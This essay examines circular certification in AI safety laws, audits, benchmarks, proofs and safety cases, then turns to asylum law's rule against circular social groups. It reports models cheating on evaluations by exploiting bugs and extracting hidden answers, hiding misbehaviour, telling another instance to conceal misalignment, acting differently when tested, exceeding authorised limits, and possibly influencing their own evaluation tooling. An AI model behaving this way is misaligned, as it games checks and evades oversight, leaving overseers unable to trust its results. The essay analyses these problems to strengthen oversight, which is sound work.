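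Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that amendments drop the prohibition and bring the text close to California's. As in California, developers must write and follow their own frameworks. New York's fines are higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

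The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require large developers to write, follow, publish and annually update a framework much like California's, and would add a yearly independent audit that the developer pays for. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. State officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary.

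An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required a similar audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In audits of company accounts, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but industry groups told California legislators that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" and has no comprehensive standards. The groups had an interest in delaying audits, but if they were even partly right, the first auditors in Illinois will have to invent the practices they are supposed to follow.

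### Where an audit of compliance leads

Under the signed SB 813, a clean audit of a powerful model in California would mean, in part, that the developer had the controls needed to follow a framework it wrote itself. The law defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise, and an AI auditor as one that conducts "covered audits" (presumably the same as the law's "covered AI audits"). These audits assess the controls necessary for compliance with state law, which includes SB 53's requirement that the developer comply with its own framework.

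The chain of references ends there, in a public document, so it isn't a loop. If the developer promises in its framework that a filter will block 99 percent of attacks and the filter blocks 93, an auditor can find that the developer failed and should report it. But if the developer had promised 90 percent, the same filter on the same model would pass. A clean audit establishes that the developer did what it said it would do. Anyone who wants to know whether that was enough has to read the framework and judge for themselves.

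SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, sets part of the standard itself. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator writes the protocol, but the law says it must include giving those users contact details for a crisis line, so an auditor could fail a company that left this out. An audit checks a developer against its own choices only where the statute leaves the standard to the developer, as SB 53 mostly does for catastrophic risks.

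Auditors could also assess whether a framework is adequate. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, licensed IVOs would check large developers twice a year for compliance and for the adequacy of their frameworks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed that month that outside evaluators publish their own view of a developer's risk assessment, including any disagreement with its conclusions. Under either arrangement, a company could follow its framework fully and still get a bad report.

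Assessing whether a framework is adequate requires a standard to compare it with. The advanced safety standards in the July version of SB 813 might have provided one, since their criteria would have included whether a developer had adopted "appropriate internal safety standards and protocols". Without a public standard, evaluators must rely on their own opinions. An independent evaluator's opinion is better than the developer's, but two evaluators may well disagree.

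### Do companies keep to standards they can rewrite?

Whether self-set standards restrain anyone is partly an empirical question, and 2026 supplied a prominent case on each side.

Anthropic had pledged for years to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the worst case for a self-set standard. The pledge mattered most in a race, when a developer loses the most by pausing, and the new policy removes it in that situation. People who had relied on the pledge could do nothing about the change except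 complain.

California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented it. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for that law, so the pledge may never have been enforceable under it. Even if it had been, SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at will, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows a developer to relax a threshold after a bad test result and release the model before publishing the change. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point for high-risk systems, because it requires providers to test against thresholds they have defined beforehand.

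A developer that did this would still have to put its reasons in writing, under a law that penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and newspapers could compare the dates. A private policy protects the public much less, because a company can quietly reinterpret it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a developer's own standard can constrain it. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. By that account, OpenAI gave up the launch because the model did not meet the company's own standard. The legal penalty can hardly explain the decision, because a fine of $1 million is trivial next to the revenue from a leading model.

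It is less clear that the standard explains the decision to withhold the model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless then under any policy, or none. The decision became public through a newspaper report about internal tests, so outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better result would have led to a release.

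The two cases are compatible. OpenAI kept to a standard when breaking it would have looked terrible, and Anthropic rewrote one when keeping it might have meant losing its place among the leaders. A self-set standard seems to constrain a developer somewhat when a specific result contradicts it and people who know the standard can see that, but much less when the developer can revise it calmly in advance. If that is right, a statute can help most by restricting when the developer may revise its standard. SB 53 adds publicity but doesn't make a developer wait before revising.

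The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds less than any of these laws. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's report on the signing (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

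The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor. But an auditor who checks internal controls that the company designed is in the same position as the California auditor with the 90 percent filter, and the accord imposes no fine on a company that ignores the findings. A signatory that told customers it had controls it lacked might face a claim for deceiving them, but if it made no such claims and did nothing, no court could enforce its promise to the President.

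## Certifying alignment by test, argument or proof

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework without deciding whether the model is aligned. Deciding that requires technical evidence, usually test results, a mathematical proof, or an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. All three can become circular, depending largely on what "aligned" meant before the checking began.

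### When a sound certificate is an empty one

A certificate is *sound* if every system that receives it is aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, states this formally for a procedure that examines a system and returns the verdict "aligned" or "unaligned". Leaving out the small tolerance for imperfection that Agarwal allows, the condition is

for every system s: Pass(s) → Aligned(s)

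where the arrow means "if … then". A single system that passes without being aligned refutes it. Suppose a certifier passes a coding assistant, and a bank later discovers that the assistant has been hiding security holes in the bank's software. The certificate was unsound, and the bank can prove it.

Now suppose a drafter defines an aligned system as one that passes. If we replace "Aligned(s)" with its definition, the condition becomes

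for every system s: Pass(s) → Pass(s)

which is true whatever the procedure does, even if it passes everything. This is status by certificate in symbols. The same substitution also makes the procedure *complete*, which means that it passes every aligned system.

The soundness condition is a tautology only if the definition and the certifier use the same test. Suppose the definition requires acceptable answers to all 500 questions on a published list, but the certifier asks only 50 of them. The condition could then be false, because a model could pass the 50 and fail one of the other 450. The definition would still be far too narrow. Agarwal objects that any definition of alignment that someone can certify from a finite set of observations reduces alignment to passing tests, since a model could behave well on the list and arbitrarily everywhere else.

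Alignment can also be defined more broadly. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) mentions rules, preferences and reward functions as ways to specify it. A certificate of alignment could be wrong under any of these definitions, but some are much easier to check than others.

Rules can be the easiest to check. If the rule is "The assistant never transfers money without the account holder's confirmation", one entry in a bank's records can show that the assistant broke it, although a rule against "deceiving" or "harming" people needs those terms defined further. If alignment means ranking outcomes as the people affected would, an evaluator can offer the model pairs of outcomes and compare its choices with theirs. But the evaluator can offer only so many pairs, and has to decide whose preferences count. Reward functions are the hardest to check, because they concern the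 objective a system pursues. A delivery robot that aims to satisfy customers and one that aims for high ratings will behave alike until they get a chance to post the ratings themselves.

### What does a benchmark measure?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Its designers often want to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as honesty or harmlessness. Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct.

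*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists introduced in the 1950s. Scores on different tests of the same construct should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If scores on two honesty tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a vocabulary test, all three tests may be measuring general ability.

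These checks make sense only if the construct is more than the test score. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed, at least as a starting point, that intelligence is what the tests test. Under that definition, intelligence is a status conferred by the test, so no intelligence test could be invalid.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring. The reviewers considered 52.2 percent of those definitions widely agreed and the rest contested, so only about two in five benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41) had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Alignment benchmarks often used contested definitions, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as their example. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence of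 construct validity. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The risk of circularity is greatest for the 22 percent of benchmarks that don't define what they measure, because readers can learn what "safe" or "fair" means only from the scoring.

Most safety benchmarks lack outside support for their definitions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38 percent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. Most of the others in effect use standards their developers set. In 79 percent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate or failure rate, which can count an insult and a recipe for a nerve agent as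 one failure each.

Yu and colleagues suggest connecting scores to the world by multiplying a model's failure rate on a kind of request by how often real users make that request. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. In a large sample of real conversations, 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. Multiplying gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful ones per 100,000 requests, a much bigger difference than the refusal rates suggest. How often people ask for something doesn't depend on the benchmark's definition of safety, so it gives the result an independent basis, but it doesn't measure how much harm each answer does.

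A benchmark's validity also depends on whether the property it is supposed to measure exists. Developers and buyers commonly read HELM Safety, which averages the results of five benchmarks, as a measurement of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether the construct that one of the five, HarmBench, is supposed to measure exists. Suppose models that reliably refuse to help with weapons are no more likely than others to refuse to help with fraud. There would then be no single tendency to refuse harmful requests for an average of the two refusal rates to measure.

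### Systems that no test can tell apart

Suppose a benchmark has an agreed definition and good evidence of validity. Its results still come from a limited number of interactions, and Santos-Grueiro proves a theorem about what follows from them. It makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Systems can respond to cues that distinguish a test from ordinary use.
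3. Two possible systems behave identically in every test situation but differently elsewhere.

A behavioural test cannot distinguish an aligned system from one that behaves well only in the test if every record the evaluator might collect is equally probable for both. A pass shows that a system behaves well in the test, but some systems that pass may behave badly everywhere else.

Santos-Grueiro's example is a simulated agent that has to get past lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has blue guardrails, but in real use only half of the layouts have them. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. All three would receive the same certificate if it were based on test results alone.

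The proof is short because the third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and the theorem does not establish how often such pairs occur in practice. Santos-Grueiro showed that they can occur in a language model by training a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces the problem.

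There is better evidence that leading models can detect when they are being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model's outputs had so often included suspicions that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

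More realistic tests would help, and Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much. If tests and real use are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, and V is the largest difference that this can make to the probability of any action. If I is 0.005 (in natural units of information), then V is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. That would be reassuring about rudeness but not about sabotage. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would have to show that I was below 0.000000005, which seems out of reach for any test that people could recognise as one.

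### A scoring rule can change the property

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, showed how much can depend on this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. For example, it exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

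| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

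The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its recorded behaviour are the same in every row. An employer who wants honest work would count cheating as failure. A security agency that wants to know what the model could achieve by any means might count at least some of it as success. Neither choice is circular, because each measures a different property that can be described without mentioning METR's test. A law would be circular if it required extra safeguards for models with "a time horizon above 40 hours, as determined by the evaluator". Whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that threshold would then depend on how the evaluator chose to count cheating, which the law had left open.

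METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

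### Certifying a failure rate

Statistical certificates support a narrower claim. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure modelled on aviation. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the *domain*, the range of inputs the certificate covers. A tester then samples from that domain and calculates an upper bound on how often the system fails. The system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

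The simplest version of the calculation uses trials with no failures. Suppose the authority will accept one failure in 10,000. If a system really fails that often, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 29,956:

(1 − 0.0001)²⁹⁹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.05

About 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The 95 percent is not the probability that the system is safe. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 30,000 different questions.

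The number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. Levy and Perl's main example is a car's emergency braking system, and they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation. Even if one trial counted as an hour of driving, showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl use a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which also allows for some failures. With a margin of one in a billion, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that processed a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years to process them.

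One method for testing neural networks makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph, and uses the network's confidence scores to estimate how often such changes would cause a mistake. It starts with inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A system that missed one pedestrian in five in clear photographs might still do very well on variations of the other four, so testers must measure its ordinary error rate separately. Its estimates do not cover malicious attacks. The method's formal guarantee also requires the scores to follow a normal distribution, which they often fail to do when the tester introduces typing errors into text for a language model.

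The proposal's main strength is that anyone can check a certificate by testing the system again with the same limit and domain, and the new result will either support the certificate or refute it. This depends on the authority fixing both in public beforehand. Levy and Perl insist that the authority must not let the developer set the acceptable failure rate. They do want developers to help regulators choose the domain, because developers know how people will use the product, but this gives developers some influence over how hard the test is. A braking system may be correctly certified for dry roads in daylight and still be dangerous on a wet night. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen domain could produce a certificate of "compliance against a flawed metric".

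### What a proof proves

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without anyone testing each one. For instance, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine will put every possible list in order. But a proof only shows that a system meets a specification, which may fail to capture safety. Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot never exceeds one metre per second when its sensors detect a person within two metres. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot may still run into a worker whom the sensors miss. Defining a safe robot as one with such a proof would be status by certificate again, because the robot would count as safe simply for having the proof.

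Three preprints from 2026 argue that proofs have a further limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an imaginary AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must refuse any program that would ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. A program can also run any other computation and open the safe only when the computation ends. A rulebook that certified every harmless program and no harmful one would therefore identify every computation that never ends, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s shows that no procedure can do this.

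The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no method can identify every harmless program. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can keep a list of recognisably safe kinds of program and refuse the rest. Linux similarly admits certain extensions to its core only if it can prove them safe. Hard cases are also not necessarily common. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, a test that ran each one for 128 steps missed none of the known violations. The difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, so these results offer little reassurance if the programs' author might be a hostile AI. The theorem also takes the "forbidden action" as given, so it doesn't address whether anyone has specified harm correctly.

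Agarwal's preprint concludes that no procedure for certifying the alignment of neural networks can be sound, complete and reasonably fast for every system, although any two of these are achievable together. Part of the argument relies on an established result that checking even simple properties of neural networks can take impractically long in the worst case, assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science. The other part is that finite evidence may not distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a system answers "yes" to any number above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. An inspector who asks only about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get the same answers from systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, and so must pass both or refuse both.

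This part of the proof assumes that inspectors learn about a system only by asking it questions. An inspector who could read the threshold in the program's code would not need to ask any. Nobody can yet read a large model's alignment from its parameters, but the theorem doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that no algorithm can always tell whether a certified system that rewrites itself will remain safe after its next change. The argument relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The argument assumes a system that can carry out any computation, with no limit on memory or on how it may change itself.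 According to Agarwal, today's language models do not strictly meet the first condition, because they have fixed limits on how much text they can process and how precisely they calculate.

The best reply to all three preprints is that they concern procedures meant to work for every system. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but people can still prove that a particular program does, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that it may be possible to verify one fixed system at one moment. Developers can also design systems so that proofs are possible, and require a new proof with every update. They must then reject safe designs and updates that they cannot prove safe.

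All three papers are preprints, so their new arguments may not have been peer reviewed, but the older theorems they build on are secure. In practice, the size of current models is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. Levy and Perl report that exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern language model contains.

### Arguments that assume their conclusion

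Because no single test or proof covers everything, developers may combine evidence in a safety case. A safety case can make its assumptions visible, which is its main advantage over a list of scores. It can also assume what it is supposed to prove, as in this invented example:

1. The model will not sabotage its users' work, because it sabotaged nothing in 10,000 test tasks.
2. The test tasks are good evidence about real use, because the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.
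3. The model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, because it is aligned and has no reason to.

The third step relies on the model's alignment, which includes not sabotaging people's work. This circularity is easy to see in a three-line argument, but in a 200-page document the third step might be a footnote in another team's appendix. A reviewer can look for circularity by supposing that the model is misaligned and checking which evidence would disappear. Here the 10,000 clean results would remain, since a misaligned model avoiding detection would produce them too.

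One repair is to replace the third step with something that doesn't depend on alignment, such as an experiment showing that the model cannot distinguish the test tasks from real ones. Another is to argue that even a misaligned model couldn't do serious harm, because it lacks the necessary capabilities or because other safeguards would stop it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concentrated on measuring capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

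GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI detected this and shared incidents with METR. METR found that reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning isn't circular, but a clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour when nobody knows what share of misconduct the monitors catch. OpenAI can't infer that share from the incidents it detects, but it could estimate it by planting misconduct and counting how much the monitors find. METR says that outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

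### Models that judge other models

People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so evaluators increasingly use one language model to grade another. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring. Yu and colleagues report that designers of safety benchmarks typically compare scores against a "truth" that comes from an automated labeller or a language model judge.

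Some researchers want to automate much more. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that was aligned enough to help align more capable ones. But someone first has to establish that this system is aligned enough. If the evidence comes from another model, that model's alignment must be established too, and if two models are used to certify each other, the evidence is circular.

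A judge can be unreliable without being hostile. Santos-Grueiro cites research in which language models favoured their own answers, were influenced by the order of the options, and struggled to grade tasks they couldn't do themselves. There is now some evidence that judges could be hostile too. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included the model trying to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the text the monitor checks may contain such instructions.

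Circularity can also enter through the testing software. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities, but didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. The disclosure was commendable, but Anthropic judged the risk small partly because it had assessed the model as not dangerously misaligned. That assessment supports the judgement only to the extent that it rests on evidence the model could not have affected.

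Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors can never solve the problem, because any supervisor that could audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs supervision. This is too pessimistic where a simpler system can check the supervisor's work. Finding a formal proof may take a brilliant mathematician or a powerful model, but a small, well-understood program can check each step, and that program doesn't need to be aligned. Likewise, if a judge claims a program crashes on a certain input, an engineer can test the claim by running the program on that input.

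Most judgements about alignment don't come with evidence of that kind, so people have to check a sample. Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade chatbots' answers to teenagers in distress, and compared its grades with an expert's on 30 items. The grades matched exactly on 77 percent of them, but with so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 88 percent. The grades differed mainly when the expert saw an unstated meaning, which may be exactly what matters when a teenager is hinting at suicide.

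A larger check can support a definite claim. Suppose a judge approves 100,000 conversations, and people who haven't seen its verdicts read 300 of them, chosen at random. If they find no violations, then by the same reasoning as for the 30,000 trials, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the approved conversations contain a violation these readers would recognise. That could still be nearly 1,000 conversations. The sample can't reveal faults the readers would miss, such as a subtle security hole in 10,000 lines of code. Planted faults can help here too, provided they are about as hard to find as real ones.

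## Asylum law's rule against circular groups

American asylum law has an express rule against circular definitions, and judges have argued for about twenty years over what it forbids. The rule applies to people who claim they face persecution for belonging to a "particular social group". Judges agree that the group can't simply be the people who suffered the persecution, but they disagree about groups whose description combines the harm with something else, such as farmers whom gangs have persecuted for owning farms.

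### The fifth ground

The Immigration and Nationality Act, which follows the UN's refugee treaties, defines a refugee as someone who can't or won't return to her own country because of persecution or a well-founded fear of it. The persecution must be "on account of" race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. It must also come from the government or from people the government can't or won't control.

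Asylum depends on the reason for the harm as well as the harm itself. If robbers beat a shopkeeper for his cash and a mob beats his neighbour for his religion, and the police help neither, only the neighbour has a ground for asylum. The same five grounds apply to "withholding of removal", a related protection against deportation that requires a higher probability of harm.

The Act doesn't define "particular social group", and read literally the phrase could cover almost any collection of people. In *Matter of Acosta* (1985), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, interpreted it by comparison with the other four grounds. People can't change their race and shouldn't have to change their religion, so the Board held that members of a social group must likewise share a characteristic they can't change or shouldn't have to.

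Some applicants then proposed groups that seemed to exist only to claim asylum, and the Board added two more requirements. The current versions, which date from 2014, require that the group have clear boundaries ("particularity") and that the society in question perceive it as a group ("social distinction"). People born on a Tuesday, for example, share a trait they can't change and have clear boundaries as a group, but no society regards them as one.

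### Why the group must exist without the persecution

The shopkeeper might propose the group "shopkeepers whom robbers have beaten". This works as a description, because a hospital record would show whether he belongs, and people can recognise a beating without knowing about the group, so there is no reference loop. His reasoning is circular only when he uses the group to explain the beating, because he is then claiming that the robbers beat him for being one of the people they beat.

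If a group could be defined by its members' persecution, every victim could construct one from his own story. The fifth ground would then exclude nobody and make the other four unnecessary. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, warns against turning the ground into a "catch all" for everyone who fears persecution. In *Matter of C-A-* (2006), the Board quoted the agency's guideline that a group "cannot be defined exclusively by the fact that it is targeted for persecution". In 2014 the Board said the rule requires that a group "exist independently of the fact of persecution".

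Much of the later disagreement comes from the difference between these two formulas. The first rules out just those groups whose members have only persecution in common. A strict reader can take the second to rule out any group whose description mentions persecution.

### Women who cannot leave

The disagreement became explicit in claims based on domestic violence. In 2014, in *Matter of A-R-C-G-*, the Board accepted the group "married women in Guatemala who are unable to leave their relationship", largely because the government's lawyers had conceded the point. Attorney General Jeff Sessions used his power to overrule the Board in *Matter of A-B-* (2018), where the applicant had proposed a group of Salvadoran women who were unable to leave relationships with the fathers of their children.

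Sessions reasoned that violence or the threat of it prevents such women from leaving, so "unable to leave" is another way of describing victims of abuse. He wrote that defining a group by persecution "moots the need to establish actual persecution". He also doubted that the Guatemalan group had clear boundaries or that Guatemalans saw it as a group. But he sent the Salvadoran woman's case back to the Board for fuller analysis.

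In *Diaz-Reynoso v. Barr* (2020), Judges Christen and Bress of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read Sessions's decision in opposite ways. Sontos Diaz-Reynoso was a Mam woman from the Guatemalan highlands whose common-law husband beat her every week and forced her to work in the coffee fields without pay. She fled to the United States, which sent her back, and he threatened to kill her or her daughter unless she returned to him. Her proposed group was "indigenous women in Guatemala who are unable to leave their relationship". The Board rejected it in little more than a sentence, citing the "same circularity problem" as in *A-B-*.

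Christen, writing for the majority, held that a group is circular only if the harm alone defines it. Mentioning the harm doesn't disqualify a group that would otherwise qualify. If it did, she pointed out, a Tutsi fleeing the Rwandan genocide would lose his case by adding to his group's description that Tutsis were the targets of genocide. The Board had also assumed that only violence kept Diaz-Reynoso in the relationship. Diaz-Reynoso had given evidence of other obstacles, including her dependence on her husband's money, her limited education and a local belief that a relationship lasts until the man agrees to end it. If those obstacles kept her there, "unable to leave" did not refer to the persecution.

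Bress dissented on this point. He observed that married women in Guatemala have something in common besides abuse, yet Sessions had found the group circular. Most groups with a circularity problem also include a sex or a nationality, so a rule against groups defined *exclusively* by harm would exclude few groups beyond "victims of physical assaults". He concluded that a group breaks the rule if its definition refers to the harm at all.

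Bress probably had the better reading of *A-B-*. Diaz-Reynoso's own lawyers agreed with Bress about what Sessions had meant, although they considered it a new rule. Christen's version fits the purpose of the rule better, because a group that would exist without the persecution can't include every victim. She sent the question of whether Diaz-Reynoso's group met that standard back to the Board.

### Setting the words aside

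Christen's opinion also contains a method, which is to ignore the reference to persecution and ask whether the rest describes a social group. The First Circuit, in New England, used it in *Espinoza-Ochoa v. Garland* (Judge Rikelman, 2023), the case of a Guatemalan farmer. Juan Jose Espinoza-Ochoa found one of his two stolen cows on a gang member's land. The police arrested the gang member under pressure from a crowd, and the gang began sending Espinoza-Ochoa death threats, which continued even though he moved repeatedly.

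He described his group as a "land-owning farmer, who was persecuted" by police and gangs for owning a farm. The immigration judge believed his story but held that the words "who was persecuted" made the group invalid, and the Board agreed.

Without those words, the group is "landowning farmers". Farmers own their land before any gang arrives, and American courts had already accepted several groups of landowners. Espinoza-Ochoa had also offered evidence that Guatemalans might see such farmers as distinct, including an initiative to return land to farmers who had lost it. The court told the Board to consider the group properly. It contrasted his case with an earlier one, where the proposed group was Guatemalan women who try to escape severe violence and can't get official protection. That applicant lost because she offered no evidence that anything except the persecution set these women apart.

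Rikelman treats the circularity rule as part of the social distinction requirement, because society, not only the persecutor, must recognize the group. Bress treats it as a separate requirement. A badly worded group can therefore still qualify under Rikelman's view if evidence about Guatemalan society supports it, while under Bress's view the wording alone disqualifies it.

The method works less well when the harm makes up most of the description. Ana Hernandez Guardado, whom a gang member in El Salvador had forced into a relationship, proposed a group of Salvadoran women whom gang members continually abuse and torture. She also included the death of a close relative and the lack of police protection in the description. Without the harm, the description seems to contain little beyond "El Salvadoran women".

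In *Ana Hernandez Guardado v. Pamela Bondi*, Judge Floyd (2025) declined to endorse the method for the Fourth Circuit, because persecution may be what first makes a society notice a group. He still sent the case back, because the Board had called the group circular without mentioning any facts about Guardado or El Salvador. He accepted that the Board might reach the same conclusion after a proper analysis.

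### The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits

Two southern courts have been stricter. In *Gonzales-Veliz v. Barr* (2019), the Fifth Circuit rejected the group "Honduran women unable to leave their relationship" because it regarded the inability to leave as the harm itself. The Eleventh Circuit was more careful in *Amezcua-Preciado* (2019), finding a similar Mexican group circular to the extent that fear of abuse kept the women from leaving. Earlier that year, in *Perez-Zenteno*, it had objected to a group defined "in large measure" by the risk of persecution. This test is stricter than Christen's but would still allow some groups that Bress would reject.

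Rikelman doubts that the courts disagree as much as they seem to. She found no circuit that requires courts to reject a circularly worded group even if the evidence shows that society sees it as distinct. In a 2021 case about Honduran women, for instance, the Fifth Circuit relied partly on the lack of such evidence. She may be right about applicants with excellent evidence, but Diaz-Reynoso got a second hearing from the Ninth Circuit with a proposed group much like those that lost in the Fifth and Eleventh.

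### When persecution creates a group

The most influential example in this area is that of left-handed men, from *Applicant A* (1997), in which Australia's High Court ruled against a Chinese couple who feared forced sterilisation. One of the judges used the example to explain how persecution can turn people into a social group, and UNHCR later adopted it in its guidelines.

Left-handed men are not ordinarily a social group, because few people care which hand a man uses. Suppose a government starts imprisoning them, so that employers ask about handedness, neighbours notice it, and left-handed men come to see themselves as sharing a danger. Persecution has made them a distinct group in their society. But left-handedness still defines the group, so it includes left-handed men whom the police haven't yet caught. The group "men whom the government has imprisoned" is different, because nobody belongs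 to it until the harm has happened.

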